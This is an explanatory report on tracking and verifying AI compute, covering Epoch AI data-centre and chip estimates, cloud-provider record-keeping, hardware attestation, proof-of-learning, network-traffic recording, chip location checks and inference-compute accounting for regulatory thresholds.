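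In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. It estimated on 3 December that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The list is weakest on smaller sites, which could add up to a lot of compute, and on sites outside the United States. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess, because they can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

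A data center's electrical power alone is a poor guide to its computing power. The largest site by IT power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic and has 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW but about a third more computing power, equivalent to 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 818,000 for New Carlisle. The difference comes from the chips, which analysts usually can't identify from above.

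### Chip sales and company accounts

Epoch AI infers the chips at most sites from what their owners were buying at the time, assuming that chips start running about three months after they are sold. The data come from chip makers' sales, financial filings and industry analysts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

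Chip sales also give a total to check the list of sites against. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were in operation. Such totals go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

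Ownership doesn't show which developer uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
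| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a check based instead on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million, very close to the capacity-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000.

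The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 GW for its power capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. By that figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but can't tell which is right. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's compute goes to its frontier lab.

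### Estimates for individual models

Analysts prefer to estimate a model's training compute from published details, using either the 6ND formula or the number of chips and their running time. Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades the results by confidence. The 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. For the 200-billion-parameter example model, whose true figure is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even a confident estimate would run from 6 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU threshold. The Commission expects developers to be accurate to within 30%.

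When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It plots the scores of models with known training compute and reads off how much compute a given score usually takes. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

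This method fails for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer and so score higher than expected from their training compute. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Eight have no compute figure and were included because of their performance and their developers' resources: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

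Epoch AI does not appear to have published a compute figure for any closed model released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", but this is one writer's guess. Extrapolating from earlier models is risky. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* argues that OpenAI's training compute fell from one flagship model to the next, even as its total spending on research and development compute rose.

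### What a 100 MW site could train

Suppose an analyst concludes that a site has 100 MW of IT power and wants to know how much training it could do in 90 days. At about 1.4 kW per chip, it holds about 71,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it:

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Both chip figures roughly fit the H100. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 W, which reduces the number of chips that 100 MW can power to about 69,000. The speed figure is about the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 W per chip but is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so the same 100 MW provides 76% more computing power.

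The table repeats the calculation with these figures, at the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs.

| Chips on the site | 30% utilisation | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69,000 H100s, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 69,000 H100s, 8-bit | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 48,000 GB200s, 16-bit | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 48,000 GB200s, 8-bit | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10²⁶ |

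The highest result is nearly six times the lowest, and chip type and number format account for more of that difference than utilisation does. All 12 results are above California's threshold of 10²⁶. Even if the site's true power were lower by a factor of 1.4, the lowest result would still be 1.1 × 10²⁶.

However, these figures are upper limits, because they assume that every chip spent all 90 days on one training run. Many chips may have been serving users instead, and satellite images can't show the difference because chips draw power and give off heat in both cases. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development and half to serving users. A site that split its compute in both these proportions would use 5% of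 it for final runs. For H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely above the EU threshold and far below California's.

The ceiling also applies only to this site and these 90 days, and a developer could train the same model for longer or across several sites. At the largest sites, the ceiling is too high to be very useful. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days.

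### Cloud companies as record-keepers

The company that runs a data centre has much better information. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify any customer seeking enough compute to train a frontier model, much as banks identify their account holders. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for these companies, in which they would secure the infrastructure, record how much compute each customer uses, check customers' declarations against those records, and cut off customers who break the rules.

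Cloud companies already collect most of the data this would require, as Heim and colleagues found from privacy policies and interviews with six providers:

| Data | Already collected? | What they reveal | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, bank account and IP address | Yes | Who is renting | By faking many of them |
| Billing records, such as chips rented and hours used | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used | Very difficult |
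| Cluster data, such as power draw and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether machines are working on one job, and what kind | By disguising the job, at a cost in efficiency |
| Chip data, such as how busy the cores and memory are | By some providers | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | By disguising the job, at a cost in efficiency |
| The customer's code and training data | No | Which model and which data | Providers can't normally inspect these |

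A provider can use billing records to repeat the 100 MW calculation for a single customer instead of a site. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, that many H100s would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 would be enough unless they assumed a slower version of the H100. Either way, very few customers rent on this scale, and a provider could investigate each one thoroughly.

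The cluster data can help distinguish training from serving. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet, whereas a service for the public constantly exchanges data with its users. In one experiment, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and commercial data centres are more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues would therefore combine automatic classification with customers' own declarations and follow up doubtful cases.

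Reinforcement learning has probably made classification harder since then, because the model also generates answers during training, and that part of the run may look like ordinary use.

A customer could also split a training run between providers so that each has only part of the record. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information securely and record both the rate and the total of a customer's compute use. They also argue that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so a customer would need more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set just above current models. This argument holds for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ between two providers and keep each part under the threshold.

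### Checking who the customer is

Usage records are of little use if the customer is a front for someone else. Cloud companies may hold identity documents, tax numbers and bank details, but a determined customer can fake some of these or rent through another company. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks do on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the company. Such checks would be far too expensive for every cloud customer but reasonable for the few who rent tens of thousands of chips.

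The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme in early 2024. It would have made US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and put US providers at a disadvantage. The proposal also left out domestic customers, who include most of the leading developers. The requirement to report foreign training runs came from the executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

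### When the cloud company isn't independent

A cloud company is a useful check on a developer only if it has no reason to help the developer hide something. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to companies that run their own data centres. By Epoch AI's median estimates, these three used slightly over half of the five labs' combined compute at the end of 2025. Meta rents some compute from other companies, but outsiders have no separate provider to ask about most of the compute these three labs use.

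OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so other companies have records of it. However, when Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. They warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both partners profit from fast progress. Rented compute now comes from more companies, and in 2026 Anthropic began renting from SpaceX, whose AI business competes with it. A competitor is less likely to cover for Anthropic, though it still wants the rent. It can also learn about Anthropic's plans from the records a regulator would want.

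For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest protection for whistleblowers, licences for cloud companies, direct inspections and limits on the closest partnerships. Inspections seem the most promising for developers that own their data centres. An inspector could compare a company's declared capacity with satellite images and permits, which don't depend on its cooperation. The inspector could then examine internal records to see how the company divides that capacity between training and other uses. Checking that those records are genuine is harder, though records signed by the chips themselves might help.

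### Customers' privacy

Billing and cluster data can show how much compute a customer uses, and often what kind of work it does, without exposing its code or training data. But billing and cluster data are still sensitive. Competitors could infer from a sudden increase in usage that a new model is coming, and detailed chip measurements could reveal something about the data a customer is processing. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to the largest customers and have providers contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect privacy better than regular reporting, but it would leave the regulator dependent on the provider's judgement, which is a serious weakness when the provider and developer are partners.

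Customers abroad may object more strongly, since a US provider would be giving the US government information about them. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues propose, as one option, that the provider report to the customer's own government if it is an ally (to France for a French developer, for example), and that government could then share some of the information with the US. This would take longer to negotiate than a US rule, but European customers would be more likely to accept it.

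### Public reporting of power and chips

Some governments already collect data on data centres for environmental reasons. Under an EU directive that Heim and colleagues described in 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT capacity must report their energy performance, including installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. A 100 MW site is 200 times that minimum. Its report would replace the satellite estimate of its power with a measured figure, and its energy consumption would show how heavily it was used. Epoch AI says the average power draw of AI data centres is typically 60–80% of their capacity, so the reported consumption could noticeably lower the ceiling on the site's compute.

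These reports would show less about what the compute was for. An annual total could conceal a 90-day training run, and a figure for the whole site doesn't separate tenants. The directive also doesn't apply in the United States, which has most of the largest sites. There, outsiders rely on air-quality permits, tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers, and local governments differ in what they put online. The cluster reports under the revoked executive order would have given the federal government some of the missing information.

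Heim and colleagues also mention a registry of advanced chips, where companies would have to record each sale and transfer. The registry would show which chips an owner has, a detail that changes the result of the 100 MW example by 76%, but it would still list rented chips under their owner's name. A simpler addition would require the owners of large data centres to name their main tenants and state how much power each one rents. Owners already have this information in their contracts and bills, and Epoch AI finds that it is often secret even when everything else about a site is known.

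## Can records of compute use be made hard to falsify?

Contracts, bills and chip logs can show a regulator who used a data centre's computing power and for what, but only if the company keeping them can't alter them unnoticed. Engineers have proposed several ways to expose false records, using cryptography, specialised hardware and inspectors. Some are available now, while others exist only as designs.

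### Three different claims

Suppose a developer declares that it trained the 200-billion-parameter example model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one cluster and broke no rules. A verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, might want to establish three things:

1. The declared job ran as described, with this model, this data and this much compute.
2. The job kept to the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain training data.
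3. The developer used no undeclared compute, either on the declared cluster or anywhere else.

Proving one claim does not prove the others. For example, a perfect record of the declared run would contain no evidence of a second run in another building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, which it takes from work by Baker and colleagues on international agreements. It also splits the third claim in two, because finding hidden work on a known cluster is a very different problem from finding a hidden cluster.

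| Method | Job ran as described | Job kept to the rules | No undeclared compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Yes, for small jobs | Yes, if software can test the rule | No |
| Re-running part of the training | Yes | Partly, through records of data and compute | No |
| Recording network traffic | Supplies evidence for a re-run | No | On the monitored cluster only |
| Checking chip location | No | Only rules about where chips may be | Partly, by revealing missing chips |
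| Physical inspection | Partly | Rules about equipment and security | At the inspected sites only |

### Attestation by the chip

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It then runs the job in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read, and produces a signed report. A similar environment on the server's main processor checks the report.

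This could show that a particular safety test gave a particular result, or that a job stayed below a compute limit, while the developer keeps the model's weights, design and training data secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a version that protects both sides. The developer supplies a model, the evaluator supplies test questions, and both approve the code that combines them. Each learns only the final result. The board says recent chips already allow some checks of this kind, though the checks probably wouldn't be secure against every government.

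The verifier has to trust the chip's design, its manufacturer and its firmware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's older system of this type. If the cryptography built into a chip becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip.

Scale is a more immediate problem. The sources Ansari reviewed describe protected computing on a single GPU, while frontier training runs use thousands. Nvidia had said its next generation would support protected computing across several GPUs, so this limit may no longer apply to its newest chips. But even a cluster that attested every job would provide no evidence about chips the developer had not declared.

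### Re-running a random part of the training

A verifier can also check a training record by repeating some of the work. Jia and colleagues proposed this as "proof-of-learning", and Yonadav Shavit adapted it for regulators. As Ansari describes the method, it has four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and notes which data it used between one snapshot and the next.
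2. It sends the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but can't be turned back into it.
3. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random, and the developer produces the records for them.
4. A computer that both sides trust checks the records against the hashes, repeats the training from one snapshot and compares the result with the next.

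The developer can't safely invent the records afterwards because it has already handed over the hashes, and it doesn't know in advance which segments the verifier will pick. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the example run has 1,000 equal segments and 10% are false, re-running 30 of them would catch the developer about 96% of the time and use 3% of the original compute, or 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If only one segment were false, the same check would find it 3% of the time. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large misstatement of compute than a small change to the training data. In Cankaya and colleagues' own scheme, if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks find at least one with 96% probability.

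The developer's data and weights can stay inside the shared computer, but both sides must trust it and need a fair way to choose the segments. An honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips can round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier must therefore accept small differences, which leaves some room for dishonesty. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent work, including software released with DeepSeek-V4, that makes a model's results exactly reproducible under fixed conditions. This should help, though much of the work concerns running models rather than training them.

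Ansari lists proof of training among the methods that still need research. Existing versions have not been proven secure, and none works at the scale of a frontier training run without prohibitive cost. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, are still too slow for a run that large.

### Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre

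Re-running training can confirm the work a developer declares, but the cluster may also have done undeclared work. To address this, Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The developer would then have to account for any record the verifier chose, so it would struggle to get the results of secret work out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI governance initiative, had proposed a similar "digital perimeter".

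Their design places a "Secure Gateway Device" on the links between the cluster and the outside world. Network messages have technical fields, such as port numbers, in which a sender could hide information. The device overwrites these fields with random values and sends the messages out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible. It also hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the originals.

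Later, the verifier picks some hashes. The developer must send the matching prompts and outputs to a separate secure facility, which runs the model again and checks that it produces the same traffic. With enough of these checks, the verifier can conclude that the declared work left the cluster little time for anything else.

Unusually, the two sides don't have to trust any processor in common. Each contributes to the random values, and neither can change its contribution after seeing the other's. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The developer can therefore confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The paper suggests grouping at least ten tokens together to stop the verifier from guessing short pieces of text from their hashes.

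Nobody has built the device, but the authors simulated it in Python, and the simulation processed about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving users at full capacity would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They expect to close this gap by spreading the work over many faster devices, and they cite similar traffic-cleaning equipment that has run at 100 gigabits per second.

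The storage needs and costs are also estimates. In the worst case, the developer would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would take up 200 petabytes. Grouping messages could reduce both figures by orders of magnitude. The authors think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

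Some information could still leave unnoticed. The largest remaining leak is through the model's outputs, which vary slightly for reasons the verifier can't fully check. The paper estimates that, at worst, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly reproducible outputs would prevent most of this leakage. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre, and it depends on guards or inspectors to ensure there is no other connection.

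Cankaya and colleagues leave it to other methods to check whether the declared work was legal and whether there is undeclared compute elsewhere. Their calculations assume a cluster that serves users, so a training cluster would need its own analysis.

### Checking where chips are

A verifier looking for undeclared compute can start with missing chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most discussed way to locate chips remotely. A "landmark" server at a known place messages a chip and measures how long it takes to receive a signed proof of the chip's identity. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. A slower reply would be inconclusive, because ordinary network delays make chips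 look further away than they are.

The verifier must trust the landmark servers and trust that each chip's key is secret. The developer reveals roughly where its chips are but nothing about what they compute. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The technique's creators have demonstrated it on H100s. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports such checks, accepts that software is easier to deceive than purpose-built hardware but says the hardware would need much more research.

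The United States is close to passing a law that would require some form of check. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips being smuggled to China. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate added a version to its annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to keep it in the final bill, which Congress still had to pass.

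The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. The check need not involve signals from the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also allowed on-site audits and certain written assurances from US companies that still controlled the chips. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

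Chipmakers' statements about whether this is feasible have been inconsistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two unnamed sources who said Google's parent company already tracks its own AI chips.

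Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is roughly 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The tool could become a useful source of location records, but they would come from a company with a commercial interest in its customers passing the audit.

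### Physical inspection

Inspectors at a declared site can check things that anyone monitoring remotely has to assume. They could count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register of sales, and look for network cables that bypass the recording equipment. They could also keep chosen machines sealed between visits. The developer could keep its code, data and weights secret, though inspectors would learn the site's layout and capacity.

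For inspection to work, the verifier must trust its inspectors and have access to the whole site, preferably at short notice. Ansari considers inspection ready to use and notes its long record in nuclear arms control. The main drawbacks of inspection are the labour it takes and the gaps between visits. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the US government could accredit independent auditors to do more of this work, but no such accreditation exists yet.

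Inspectors also need to know where to go, and satellite images are less likely to reveal smaller sites.

### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari reviewed research published between 2022 and 2026 and sorted 20 hardware-level methods by readiness. Seven monitor compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some of the methods, such as export controls and customer identity checks, are policies that depend on control of hardware and don't involve new equipment.

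The ratings follow technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale on which 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a system in regular use. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Customer identity checks, chip registers, software-based location checks, attestation with existing commercial features |
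| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Compute meters built into chips, proof of training, attestation that can withstand a hostile government, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Joint approval of training runs by several governments, built-in limits on communication between chips |

These ratings are one author's judgement of published work. No panel of experts reviewed them, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress. Ansari also repeats engineering figures from other papers without testing them. The taxonomy has no rating for the traffic-recording device, which would probably belong under "requires R&D" because its parts exist but nobody has combined them.

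Some of these methods, including compute meters, are taking a long time because they need new hardware. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them. A secure meter would need new circuits. One design would add less than 1% to the chip's area, so space isn't the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such hardware would take 18 months to four years, and that installing it in enough data centres would take another four years. If work began now, the meters would come into wide use between 2032 and 2034.

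Ansari argues that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed, though physical inspection is an important exception. He also warns that time is limited. Governments can insist on new chip features because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but he roughly projects that this concentration could end between 2032 and 2036.

### Verification between rival states

Much of this research is preparation for a possible agreement between governments that don't trust each other, particularly the United States and China. When an interviewer asked US Vice-President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. Cankaya and colleagues quote his answer to show why any such agreement would need verification. If each side could check the other's compute, both could accept a limit without relying on the other's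 word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that verification could deter violations and let governments prove they are complying.

The experts the board heard from disagreed on whether hardware could do this. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic thought it impossible. This is difficult partly because a government would hold its own chips and could spend heavily on tampering with them. The board says that the equipment would have to detect and respond to tampering, and that several countries would need to examine it for hidden access.

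Ansari thinks AI hardware doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as it shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. Even a capable government would find it expensive to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could examine a sample for damage. He considers a flaw introduced during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip in a production run. The comparison with nuclear seals is convincing for tampering after delivery but much less so for this kind of flaw.

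New hardware features could also make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises this objection to location checks in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text does not require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation. This addresses concerns about remote shutdown, but any added software can contain mistakes, so independent security testing would still be necessary.

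Foreign buyers may object to monitoring even if it is secure. DQIndia's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. It also says a recent version of the bill raises the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would reveal far more than a chip's location. Even location and capacity can be strategic secrets for governments. The UN board suggests that rivals could run their most sensitive work in neutral data centres that they would build and guard together. That would reduce the need to inspect each other's sites, but each side would have to put valuable models in a building it only partly controlled.

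Undeclared compute is still the hardest problem for a treaty. A researcher quoted by Transformer says smugglers sometimes move 10,000 GPUs in one shipment. If these were H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than enough to train the example model. Location checks might reveal that such chips had left their approved site, but only if the chips supported the checks and someone had registered them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's tracking software would not cover those chips, so a treaty would also need records from the factories that make them.

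## How can compute used after training be tracked?

Even a complete and accurate record of a training run doesn't include the computing power a model uses once deployed. Developers already measure much of this inference compute because they bill customers for it, but regulators don't receive the totals and couldn't easily check them.

### How the same model becomes more capable

A model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. A program can ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer, and an agent can call it hundreds of times in a row, using tools between calls. All of this uses inference compute but doesn't add to the model's training compute, so it doesn't change where the model falls relative to the legal thresholds.

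Early evidence that using more compute on each problem improves results came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart in which o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rises with the compute it uses per problem. Another chart, from the organisation ARC Prize, covers models from the small o1-mini to the much larger o3 and shows no plateau in performance across a 10,000-fold range of compute. Because this second chart compares different models, better training probably accounts for some of the gain.

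Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting inference compute into its training equivalent, counting both in factors of ten:

effective factors of ten = factors of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × factors of ten of inference

For the 200-billion-parameter example model, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using about 12 times as much inference compute on each task would be like raising its training compute to 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. This multiple depends on the 0.7 figure, which is uncertain. The studies Ord cites, from 2021 and 2023, put that figure between 0.5 and 1, which would make the multiple anywhere from 6 to 31.

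The gain from extra inference also depends on the task. It is largest for problems that take people a long time or have answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Some techniques stop helping at a certain point, and Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Each kind of task would need its own inference-adjusted capability figure, so a developer can't state a single one for a model.

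### Counting the operations

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the cost of training on that token. If the example model processes a trillion tokens a day, the total is:

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day

The example model trained on 15 trillion tokens. After 45 days in service, it has processed 45 trillion tokens and used as much compute as it did in training. The parameter count cancels out of this comparison, so any model reaches that point once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on.

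*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, notes that a widely used system's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. The example model's inference compute would reach only about eight times its training compute after a year and, at the same rate, would take 12 years to reach a hundred times.

The 2N approximation omits several things, some of them large:

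- **Long contexts.** To produce each token, a model also compares it with the earlier text. In a conventional design with 100 layers and an internal width of 13,000, which has about 200 billion parameters, this comparison costs as much as the 2N term once the context reaches roughly 78,000 tokens. Many newer designs reduce this cost.
- **Caching.** A provider can store its work on a prompt and reuse it, which avoids most of the computation for those tokens.
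- **Sparse models.** As with training, only active parameters count. If the example model activated a tenth of them, the daily total would be 4 × 10²² FLOP.
- **Supporting work.** Safety classifiers, image processing and discarded draft answers all use compute that may not appear in the token count.

The formula also estimates the amount of arithmetic, not the number of chips needed to do it. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, about 11,600 H100s could perform 4 × 10²³ FLOP in a day. A real service would probably need more, because chips generating text are often idle while data is fetched from memory, and the provider needs enough chips for the busiest hour.

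### Twenty ways to monitor or control inference

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, published in September, applies the method of his earlier review of hardware to inference. He sorts 20 mechanisms into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale of readiness:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | Token accounting, separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens, records of the region serving a request, customer identification, signed tool calls, evaluation reports, source logs, visible reasoning, and all seven enforcement mechanisms, such as output filters, rate limits and off-switches |
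| Near-term (2) | The technology exists but needs integration, in roughly 2–3 years | Logs of which experts a model activates, attested inference |
| Requires R&D (2) | Key parts are missing, for roughly 5–10 years | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative (1) | No provider has a working version | Energy monitoring for each request |

The 15 "currently deployable" ratings in the top row mean only that a company sells something a regulator could build on. For example, evaluation reporting is in the top row, although no provider signs its results cryptographically. Similarly, region records show where a provider routed a request but not which chips ran it.

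The evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026. Ansari confirmed that each feature appeared in its cited source but did not read all the documents in full or test the features. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, the second rater was more cautious by one step.

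Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Because there were only seven items, changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. This level of agreement is reasonable support for the readiness ratings, but nobody repeated the more important part of the analysis, which assessed whether the mechanisms still work when someone tries to defeat them.

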